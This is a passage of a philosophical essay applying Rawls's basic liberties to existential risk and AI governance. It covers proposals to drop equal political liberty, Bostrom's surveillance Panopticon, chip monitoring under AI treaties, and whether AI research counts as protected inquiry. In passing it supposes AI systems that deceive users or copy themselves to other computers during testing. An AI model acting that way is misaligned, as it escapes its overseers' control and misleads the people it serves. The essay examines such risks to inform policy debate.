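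Porter and Gibbons argue for dropping equal political liberty as a requirement of justice. Their argument is about the principles themselves, so it avoids this objection.

The parties do not know which generation they belong to, so they have to choose principles they would want earlier generations to have followed. Porter and Gibbons think no generation would want its ancestors to have ignored existential risk. They answer the objection that people who never exist because of an extinction cannot complain about it by arguing that Rawls bases duties to the future on fair cooperation between generations, and does not need to identify particular future people. The risk also matters to people alive now. Porter and Gibbons cite philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that total existential risk over the next century is about one in six.

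Nobody can compare how political systems perform in existential catastrophes, because there would be no second chance to use the lesson. Porter and Gibbons look instead at how well democracies make decisions about remote, unlikely and complicated problems in general. They find three defects:

- Voters are ignorant. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains little from studying policy. Politicians then have a reason to offer what badly informed people want.
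- Voters are irrational. An unreasonable political belief costs the individual voter almost nothing, while giving it up may cost them friends.
- Democracies favor the short term. Politicians want visible benefits before the next election and can leave the costs to people who are too young to vote or not yet born. Many also depend on money from organizations with short-term interests.

They compare the parties to a man named Forrest betting on several horse races. He has no time to inspect all the horses, but he sees one limp past with casts on three legs. The other horses might be in worse condition, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win every race. Similarly, the parties cannot examine every possible political system, but they know that democracy has defects and that no single system is likely to be best everywhere.

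Porter and Gibbons conclude that the parties have reason to prefer "political experimentalism", which would permit societies to try some systems without equal political liberty. These could include epistocracy, which gives more power to people who know more, and lottocracy, in which citizens chosen by lot replace elected politicians. Rawls thinks that either a private-property economy or a socialist one could be just, depending on a country's history and circumstances, and Porter and Gibbons would treat political systems in much the same way.

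They try to meet Rawls's test for an unequal liberty and would also keep his rule that inequalities must benefit everyone. Under that rule, an epistocracy that gave engineers extra votes would be permissible only if it also made the other voters better off.

Porter and Gibbons do not defend autocracy, so their argument would not cover a council with its own police and weak checks. They also set aside what they regard as Rawls's most important argument for equal political liberty, that it supports citizens' self-respect, and they accept that such considerations might outweigh theirs. Because the risk from misaligned AI is disputed, they rest their case on less controversial dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

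### Do democracies neglect long-term risks?

Some evidence supports the charge of short-termism. Porter and Gibbons point to the weak response of many democracies to Covid, and say that most would have been terribly unprepared for a much deadlier virus. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. They estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A government seeking votes would therefore spend too little on preparation.

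Other evidence is more favorable to democracy. In 1998 NASA, at the urging of Congress, set out to find 90% of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth, and it reached this goal about a decade later. In 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. An impact large enough to threaten humanity may be millions of years away, so this is the kind of remote danger that voters supposedly ignore. But it was an easy case, because the program was cheap and no powerful industry opposed it, whereas limiting AI would cost some very rich companies a lot of money.

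Dictatorships have also created serious dangers. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Voters and reporters could not ask about the program because they did not know it existed.

Porter and Gibbons accept that today's democracies do better than dictatorships on several measures, including wealth and famine. They doubt that elections are the reason, because some scholars credit liberal institutions in general. They also cite the political scientist Stefan Wurster, who found that any advantage democracies had on environmental problems was limited to those that were local or technically easy to solve. Even if elections do help, an untried liberal system might do better.

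This last reply makes their position very hard to refute. In their analogy, the injured horse has beaten most of the horses it has raced against, and they are recommending horses that have never raced. They need to claim only that one of the untried systems might be better. But the parties would also want to know how likely that is and what would happen to the people with fewer political rights if the system turned out to be worse.

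### Can democracy be improved instead?

Some defenders of democracy argue that large groups make good decisions even when their members know little. They often cite a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose voters choose independently between two answers, and each voter has a 55% chance of being right. A majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

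But if each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, the same majorities will be right about 16% and less than 0.1% of the time. Porter and Gibbons think many voters are less than 50% likely to be right on important issues, partly because they make the same mistakes. Voters could follow experts or parties they trust, but choosing a reliable guide takes knowledge. The best policy on existential risk is also often not on the ballot.

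Another response is to reform democracy. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, argue that improving the long-term future should be a key moral priority in designing institutions, and democratic theorists have proposed many ways to do this. A constitution could protect future generations, and an official could enforce that protection. Parliaments could reserve seats for young people, or young people's votes could count for more. A chamber of randomly chosen citizens could study long-term problems with help from experts.

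Porter and Gibbons doubt these reforms would be enough. Voters who cared more about the future might still be wrong about how to protect it, and extra votes for the young would themselves violate equal political liberty. They think a randomly chosen chamber is more promising, because its members would have time to learn and not need to win elections. But existing proposals mostly give such chambers an advisory role, and a chamber that excluded the most ignorant citizens might do better.

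Their doubts do not show that the parties should drop the requirement of equal political liberty. A country could add a randomly chosen chamber with real powers to its elected parliament and give every citizen the same chance of serving. It could also let an expert agency stop a dangerous training run, subject to the courts and to repeal by the legislature. Rawls already allows constitutional limits on majority rule, such as judicial review, when they protect the other liberties. Porter and Gibbons reply that there is no particular reason to think the best system keeps political liberty equal. That is true, but a society can learn a great deal from systems that do keep it equal before it gives some citizens less than others.

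Porter and Gibbons's argument may also justify dropping more liberties than they want to drop. It is doubtful that free speech always minimizes existential risk, since people can use it to spread dangerous knowledge, and the same doubt applies to freedom of association. If such doubts are a reason to drop the requirement of political liberty, they seem to be a reason to drop these other requirements too. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge in their conclusion that the parties may have reason to reject other requirements that hinder the reduction of existential risk. They could drop only political liberty by arguing that the other liberties matter more to people, but they would then need to say how much risk each liberty is worth.

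People who lose their vote in an experiment with political liberty also lose the main peaceful means of ending the experiment. A society could reduce this danger by setting an end date and leaving the courts and the press independent. The society would still need years, and probably several changes of leadership, to find out whether the new system handled long-term problems better. If the AI transition happens within a decade, the results may come too late to help.

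## Would a vulnerable world justify watching everyone?

Porter and Gibbons would let a society experiment with the vote but not with its other liberties. Under universal surveillance, a country could instead keep its elections but restrict other liberties by recording everything its citizens do, in case one of them is preparing to kill millions of people. The best-known argument for building the capacity for this is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

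### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

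He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a smaller disaster could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
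- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

He then distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

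| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will use it | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make at home |
| 2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Much worse global warming |
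| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people set it off by bad luck | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

AI could create more than one of these vulnerabilities, and Bostrom's argument for surveillance covers only part of the danger. A model that helped anyone design a deadly virus would be a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence under Type 2a, because a leading developer might launch an unsafe system rather than lose to a more reckless rival. He doubts that watching citizens would help much with Type 2a, and thinks it could make conflict between states worse.

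### From easy weapons to universal monitoring

Suppose anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could close its physics departments, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. It could not remove all the glass and metal from the economy. Punishment would not deter people willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which today would mean over 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

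Reducing the number of willing attackers would help surprisingly little. Suppose the number needed to devastate civilization could be anything from one to 100,000, with each of the five factors of ten in that range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the true threshold lies between the new number and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of devastation falls by about 0.3/5, or 6 percentage points. Bostrom's own rough guess is that halving the group would remove 5% or 10% of the risk.

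Bostrom concludes that states would have to stop attackers before they acted, and he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" that could do it. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to an officer, who can question the wearer through the tag or dispatch police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces until an investigation needs them. He says the Orwellian names are intentional.

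Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to around $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is hypothetical, not an estimate of what such a system would cost to build. He adds that the savings on ordinary crime might exceed the cost.

He also thinks waiting until a black ball appears could be dangerous. A surveillance system would take years to build, whereas a blogger could spread a lethal recipe within hours. A government might therefore install the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

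### Bostrom's own warnings

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says it gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations could outweigh. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge the overall balance or recommend the Panopticon.

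He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who thought they were always on the record might become guarded and bland. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. Even a system on standby would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", which he would reduce by requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone could use the system. He also suggests that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a panic, and that some extra risk of tyranny could be worth accepting.

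The argument would still make it hard for a free country to refuse. Bostrom imagines a technology that lets one malicious person start a pandemic that kills billions. A state that didn't monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would then be a "delinquent member of the international community", much like a state that shelters terrorists. Its citizens could vote against the tags, but other countries would have grounds to overrule them.

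### Doubts about the premises

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a Friendly World Hypothesis, the hypothesis that such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and thinks people choose between the two largely on intuitions from their own field. Nielsen still takes the danger seriously, and recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, wrongly predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

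Nielsen's point about testing weakens the case for surveillance more than it weakens the vulnerable world hypothesis. If the strength of that case depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well, officials cannot say how much liberty it justifies giving up.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor. Engineers build each technology on others, so invention is less random than drawing balls blindly, and he thinks experts could map the possibilities and find the black balls in advance. Governments could then control a few lines of research instead of watching everyone. The map might be hard to draw, and it would also help attackers. Bostrom similarly notes that risk assessment can spread dangerous information.

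Ćirković also argues that totalitarian governments create some of the people they fear. His example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which the scientist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about how many people would react this way. And if Bostrom's reasoning about the apocalyptic residual is right, doubling or halving that group would change the risk by only a few percentage points.

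Tyranny would be a danger even without such radicals. A system that can stop any small group from planning an attack can also stop one from planning a protest, a strike or a coup against a dictator. People who wanted to do great harm would have a reason to seek jobs inside it. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, add that governments usually invoke security against a direct and looming threat, whereas a risk can be distant and uncertain. If a risk can justify exceptional measures, those measures may never end. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would then govern in humanity's name while serving existing powers.

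Others expect free inquiry to produce defenses as fast as it produces dangers. Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* quotes Deutsch's view that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge" and that reason and science can supply that knowledge. Vaccines, air filters and better protective equipment could make an engineered virus much less dangerous without anyone watching the people who might release it. This is a good reason to fund such work, but the knowledge may arrive too late. An attacker may also need to succeed only once, and a defense has to reach billions of people.

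### Which liberties would the tag affect?

Rawls does not list privacy as a separate basic liberty, so a law that lets the state see what people buy may not affect any basic liberty, however much people dislike it. But constant monitoring affects several of the liberties he lists.

The tag would record what people read, what they confess to a priest, and the tentative opinions they share with a friend. Many people would not test an unpopular idea in front of an official, so the tag would affect freedom of thought and liberty of conscience.

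Association often depends on confidentiality too. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the United States Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force a civil rights organization to hand over its membership list, because members whose names became public had faced threats and lost their jobs. The tag would give a government such a list for every organization, including opposition parties. It would also show how people voted, unless they could take it off in the polling booth.

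The liberty and integrity of the person include freedom from psychological oppression. A compulsory device through which the police can speak at any moment plausibly counts as such oppression.

The rule of law normally requires some ground for suspicion before the state searches a person, but the tag would search everyone all the time. If its software correctly cleared 99.9% of innocent people each year, it would still wrongly flag about 8 million of the world's 8 billion people. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would be roughly 1,000 innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had burned, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter, which would be arbitrary arrest on a vast scale.

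Defenders could reply that the tag only regulates these liberties, since it forbids no belief and everyone wears one. But it does nothing like rules of order, which regulate debate by letting speakers take turns. Because the tag restricts these liberties, a government might try to protect the central range of each by exempting confessionals, lawyers' offices and party meetings. But Bostrom's argument requires almost perfect reliability, and a plotter could use any exempt place, so a system with enough exemptions to protect the basic liberties would probably not stop the attacks.

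A restriction can still be permissible for the sake of liberty. In a world of homemade nuclear bombs, a representative citizen might well accept the tag, because few people could use their liberties while bombs kept destroying cities. The tag is much harder to justify when the weapon is hypothetical and may never exist. The 15% threshold also matters, because most people would survive a disaster at that threshold and might rebuild their institutions, which would be impossible after extinction.

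A surveillance system kept on standby would restrict people much less from day to day, particularly if officials needed a warrant to turn on a camera. Its acceptability would depend on whether citizens could trust every later government with the power to activate it.

### Do people behave differently when someone is watching?

In June 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied how views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, changed around that time. Monthly views had risen to about 3 million before the revelations, then fell to about 2.2 million within two months. Views of less sensitive articles did not fall similarly. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have raised the earlier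 figure, so surveillance probably does not explain the whole decline.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the revelations. Searches fell by a few percent for terms that raters thought might get someone into trouble with the American government.

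In an experiment for *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes and reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity. Among those who thought the monitoring was justified, the reminder made people less willing to voice opinions they believed were unpopular. This is troubling for a society that consents to surveillance, although it comes from one small study of what people said they would do.

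Not everyone changes their behavior when they learn they may be watched. In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), Sören Preibusch found little lasting increase in the use of privacy tools. People in the studies knew that an agency might see their data, but an officer who can watch them at dinner would presumably affect them more.

East Germany comes closer to that situation. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighboring counties where the Stasi, the secret police, had used different numbers of informers. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and earned less. This is only partial evidence against Bostrom's suggestion that surveillance could foster trust, because the Stasi recruited people's friends and colleagues, and cameras might not damage friendships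 in the same way.

Nielsen asks whether someone could design surveillance that protects liberty. There is no design yet, but his goal is "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are now. He is encouraged that most existing systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among people with different motives, because this means nobody has tried the obvious improvements.

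### Watching chips instead of people

Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialized chips, a great deal of electricity and usually weeks or months. A government can therefore look for large training runs without tracking individuals. The 2025 plans to make chips report their location, or to keep large clusters in monitored facilities, rely on this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check what chips are doing, including security features inside the chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it, and Baker and his coauthors warn that it would need safeguards against abuse.

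An inspector would need to know how many chips a company has, where they are, how they are connected and how many operations a training run uses. None of this reveals what citizens read or say. Inspections would mainly limit companies' control of their equipment, which is not a basic liberty, and would burden their staff to a lesser extent.

But the same chips also process users' conversations with AI. An inspector who could read those conversations would learn about people's illnesses, doubts and political opinions, perhaps in more detail than from a search history. Such monitoring would restrict freedom of thought, so the equipment should measure the amount and type of computation without exposing its content.

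The system would gradually stop working as training needs less computation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave at most 16 H100 chips unmonitored and limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations. At a realistic speed of about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, 16 H100s would need about five years for a run of that size. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, after three years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 67 days.

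Developers can also spread a training run over many places. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on three continents, using up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each of the trillion word fragments in the training data. The treaty would require approval for a run that large, but each machine had only half the number of chips that would have to be in a monitored facility. A law could count linked machines as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover the link.

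Once a developer has published a small model's weights, people can run it on an ordinary computer, where no chip inspector would see it. Monitoring chips is therefore most useful against a race between a few large developers, a kind of danger the Panopticon would do little about, and least useful when a small model can help thousands of people do great harm. A government that inspected home computers to find such models would be moving back towards the Panopticon.

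A government could instead monitor the physical steps needed to make a weapon. Someone who gets a recipe for a virus from an AI model still needs DNA and laboratory equipment. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine, and that laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous material. These measures would affect a small number of people, at the point where they could do serious harm. They would fail against a weapon made entirely from everyday materials, but no known weapon of that kind could devastate civilization.

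## Is AI research protected as a basic liberty?

A ban on AI research limits what people may try to find out, whereas chip monitoring limits what companies do with their equipment. Such a ban needs a much better justification if scientific inquiry is a basic liberty, but Rawls does not list inquiry separately. If inquiry belongs on his list, a government may ban a line of AI research only for the sake of other basic liberties. Otherwise, ordinary public safety is reason enough.

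### Does inquiry belong on the list?

Rawls's historical method of listing the basic liberties, which surveys the constitutions of successful democracies, gives some support to including freedom of inquiry. Kinzelbach notes in *The Freedom of Science and Academic Freedom* that many countries' constitutions name one or both of the freedoms in its title. In Germany, freedom of science is a fundamental right, as Hillgruber (2021) explains in *Wissenschaftsfreiheit*. China's constitution also mentions it, which shows why Rawls considers only constitutions that have worked well. But governments can generally limit this freedom by law to protect national security, and Rawls's priority of liberty is stricter about when a basic liberty may be limited.

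The American Constitution does not mention a right to do research. Delgado (1983) quotes a prediction that the Supreme Court would probably face the question within about fifteen years and would probably extend freedom of speech to scientific inquiry. According to *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science* (2009), the Court had never directly addressed the question.

The analytical method is to ask which liberties people need for the two moral powers. McLeod and Tanyi, in *The basic liberties*, think Rawls makes this test too strict by requiring that a liberty be necessary. Suppose a law confined everyone to their own metropolitan area. People could still conceivably form a plan of life and judge their institutions, so freedom to travel farther would fail the test, although it is obviously a basic liberty. McLeod and Tanyi would instead call a liberty basic if losing it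 raised the risk of stunting people's moral powers above some threshold, which they don't specify. A liberty would also qualify if it would be arbitrary coercion to restrict it for any purpose other than improving the overall scheme of liberties. On Rawls's view, coercion is arbitrary when officials cannot give reasons that other citizens might reasonably accept.

A ban on all science would clearly cross the threshold, because people cannot judge their institutions without facts, but a ban on one way of training AI models probably would not. The narrower ban also need not be arbitrary if officials could show other citizens good evidence of danger.

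Nickel puts inquiry under freedom of thought and conscience, together with belief and expression. This seems right in general, but some kinds of inquiry matter more than others. McLeod and Tanyi draw a similar distinction within satire, giving special protection to mockery of a government because it concerns the justice of institutions, but not to mockery of reality television stars' sex lives. A study of whether AI systems deceive their users helps citizens decide how to govern AI, while a study of how to make advertisements more tempting contributes very little to that decision. Much research on AI capabilities falls in between. A paper on a faster training method is mostly useful to engineers, but it can also help the public see how soon dangerous systems might arrive.

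### Arguments for a right to research

In *Scientific freedom*, Wilholt (2010) reconstructs two arguments for leaving researchers free. One is that science is a collective effort and works most efficiently when researchers are free. The other, a political argument, is that citizens rely on scientific knowledge to form their political preferences, so the major political powers should not control how scientists produce it.

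The political argument fits Rawls better, because he does not base the basic liberties on efficiency. Nickel lists the advancement of scientific knowledge among the goods for which a society may not sacrifice basic liberties. The hope of new medicines therefore cannot by itself make AI research a basic liberty. The political argument also supports independent research more strongly than research inside a few politically influential companies. Wilholt thinks each argument depends on certain preconditions and that an appeal to scientific freedom should begin a public debate rather than end it.

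Robertson (1978) argued in *Scientist's Right to Research* that if the law protects publication, it should also protect the earlier steps that make publication possible, much as it gives journalists some protection when they gather news. He accepted that scientists must not directly cause substantial harm to others. In *Science as Speech*, Ram (2017) doubts the argument because almost any activity can lead to a publication. By this reasoning, a food blogger could claim a constitutional right to bake a cake. American courts have also rarely enforced a right to gather news.

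Ram would instead judge a restriction on research by the government's purpose. Officials who fear what research on gun violence might show could ban the research, leaving no findings to discuss even if everyone remained free to discuss them. She would presume such a ban invalid because it aims to suppress knowledge, but she would presume a rule valid if it aims to prevent harm from the way scientists work, such as pressure on women to supply eggs for cloning experiments. She adapts this test from a 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card because the government had a substantial reason for the law that was unrelated to suppressing his protest.

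The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks free inquiry has limits even when the experiments hurt nobody. According to *Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi 2012), Kitcher starts from John Stuart Mill's view that the most important freedom is to pursue one's own good in one's own way. He then considers research into whether some races or sexes are naturally less able. He argues that residual prejudice makes people accept evidence of inferiority too easily and discount evidence against it, so such research can harm people who are already disadvantaged. Kitcher concludes that scientists sometimes have a duty not to pursue it.

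Kitcher does not favor a legal ban, because the public would probably see it as political censorship and the prejudice might grow. The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin objected that even a moral duty to abstain could backfire, since conscientious researchers would leave the field to people who did not care about the harm. AI developers make the same argument when they say that safer companies should stay at the frontier. A legal ban that applied to everyone would avoid this problem, but it would bring back Kitcher's worry about censorship.

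### Five activities

AI research covers several activities, which connect to the moral powers in different ways. The table lists them in the usual order, from most to least protected.

| Activity | Example | Why it matters to the moral powers | What could justify a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and discussing | Arguing that a planned system would be uncontrollable | People cannot judge their institutions without it | Only protection of the basic liberties, in the most extreme cases |
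| Publishing | A paper on a training method | Readers can check claims and challenge them | A serious danger from specific details |
| Sharing code or weights | Posting a model for anyone to download | Outsiders can test a developer's claims | Dangerous uses of the program |
| Running experiments | Training a small model to see whether it deceives people | Produces facts for public debate | Hazards of the experiment itself |
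| Building large systems | A training run on thousands of chips | Little direct connection | Ordinary public safety |

The order has exceptions. A small experiment on whether a widely used model lies about politics probably deserves more protection than posting the weights of a model that can design viruses, although experiments come lower in the table. The line between thinking and experiment is also unclear in a field where researchers test an idea by writing a few lines of code. The bottom row is easier to judge, because freedom of thought gives a person no claim to use a data center, and Rawls leaves ownership of the means of production off his list of basic liberties.

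### The hydrogen-bomb article

In 1979 the American government learned that *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written it from public sources and interviews to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of debates about nuclear weapons. A federal judge blocked the article. He reasoned that blocking it wrongly would seriously infringe free speech, but allowing it wrongly might lead to nuclear war, in which case "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot."

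The magazine appealed, but before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. The article came out that November. Ram uses the case to argue that suppression often fails because the information is already available or other people will discover it.

The judge's reasoning closely resembles the claim that a government may limit liberty to prevent a catastrophe that would end all liberty. He may have been right about the size of the harm, but the order did little to prevent it, because a reporter had been able to assemble the "secret" himself. Still, the case doesn't show that publishing is always safe. A country that knows how a hydrogen bomb works still needs rare materials and a large industry to build one, whereas someone with a better method for training AI might need only chips they already own.

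### Code, weights and outputs

In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption programs as munitions. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a license to publish one he had written. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. Three years later an appeals panel agreed and ruled the licensing rules unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

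*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how limited this protection can be. A magazine had posted a program that decrypted DVDs. Ram notes that the court treated code as speech, even object code, the form that computers run. But the court upheld an order to take the program down because the law targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed.

The distinction between expression and function can look arbitrary. The State Department allowed the export of a book of encryption programs but required a license to export a disk with the same code. McLeod and Tanyi hold that freedom of expression includes the choice of medium, so a government cannot ban the disk merely because the book is available. It would have to show that the disk is more dangerous. That was doubtful for the encryption disk, since anyone could type in the code from the book. The difference in danger is larger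 for AI, because a paper may explain how to train a model, while the weights let someone skip the training.

Weights are also harder to regard as speech than source code is, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. Someone who cannot download them usually loses a tool, but independent researchers may lose their best way of checking a company's claims. A government that limited public downloads could protect most of these researchers' work by requiring the developer to give qualified researchers access. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 capped chip sales to most countries and required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before courts had considered whether weights were speech.

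In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. A mother had sued the company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to one of its chatbots and killed himself, and the company invoked free speech in its defense. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, and the parties later settled. Legal scholars disagree on the question. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that outputs deserve protection largely because of the people who read them or use them to speak. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argues that outputs are nobody's speech and that protecting them would obstruct safety laws.

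From Rawls's point of view, the person reading a chatbot's output matters most. A law that stopped chatbots from discussing a tax proposal would interfere with people's thinking about politics, whether or not chatbots count as speakers, but a law that stopped them from designing viruses would not.

### Asilomar and hazardous experiments

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health issued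 rules for the research it funded in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

During the pause, scientists voluntarily postponed only hazardous conduct, and they could still discuss the postponed experiments and publish arguments about them. AI companies have stronger commercial reasons to continue than those scientists had. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, but the leading companies carried on.

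A legal pause could still follow the Asilomar model. If a system might copy itself to other computers while researchers test it, the experiment is dangerous whatever they plan to do with the results. A law could require them to use isolated computers, as biologists have to use sealed laboratories. Ram would presume such a rule valid. Rawls could accept it too, since people can judge their institutions without running unsafe experiments.

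### Would a research ban suppress ideas or hazards?

Some proposed bans would restrict knowledge as well as conduct. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid research into more efficient AI training methods, because these methods would make its limits on computing ineffective.

Opponents can argue that such a ban restricts the "public use of our reason", a phrase Rawls adapts from Immanuel Kant. His examples of such restrictions include a ban on discussing facts that bear on whether a society's institutions are just. How quickly AI is improving, and who benefits, are surely facts of this kind. The ban would also be presumptively invalid under Ram's test, because its purpose is to prevent certain knowledge from being produced.

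Defenders reply that a training method is more like a machine part than an opinion. Citizens can decide whether AI companies have too much power without knowing how to make a training run twice as fast. Publishing the method also immediately gives a capability to everyone with the hardware, which cannot be undone by counterargument. On this view, a ban on the method regulates hazardous conduct, even though the hazard comes from a paper.

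The reply is convincing for a narrow set of technical details, because withholding them, like withholding a virus recipe, would leave the central range of free thought intact. It is much less convincing for a ban on teaching or studying a whole field. A lecture on why larger models become more capable may help an engineer build one, but it also helps a voter judge whether the company's warnings are credible. Researchers might also avoid permitted work if they could not tell what was prohibited. A ban this broad restricts a basic liberty, so its defenders would have to show that it better protects citizens' liberties as a whole.

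Ram allows that a ban might be constitutional if the knowledge were useful only for harm. More efficient training rarely meets that condition, since it also makes medical models cheaper. She also describes a dispute over H5N1 bird flu. Teams in the United States and the Netherlands had created strains that spread easily among ferrets, which catch the same flus as people. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to withhold some details. After a 60-day moratorium and an international meeting, the board changed its mind, partly because knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The journals then published the research in full.

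Research on AI can help defenders in the same way, by revealing what to look for. The bird flu case also shows the weakness of a national ban, because suppressing the American work would not have stopped the Dutch work. An international treaty would reduce this problem if the countries able to do the research joined it.

### Can citizens judge a danger they may not study?

A research ban can also make it harder to find out whether the ban is justified. Eigi draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who thinks scientific claims become objective by surviving criticism from people with different points of view. Such criticism requires public places to voice it, shared standards, equality among participants and a willingness to respond. Longino lists secrecy among the things that prevent it. If only government scientists could study advanced AI, their shared assumptions might go unchallenged for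 years.

Secrecy also makes it harder to meet Rawls's demand for evidence that everyone can accept, because scientists normally establish such evidence by letting others repeat their tests. If a government punished independent researchers for repeating a test, the ban might still be right, but citizens would have to take the officials' word for it.

Defenders can answer that citizens can judge a dangerous thing without knowing how to build it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents who were not experts in the field to study the risks. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions, and the council agreed. But the panel heard from scientists on both sides who could speak freely about their research. A similar panel on AI would need to hear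 from critics as well as from the officials who wanted the ban.

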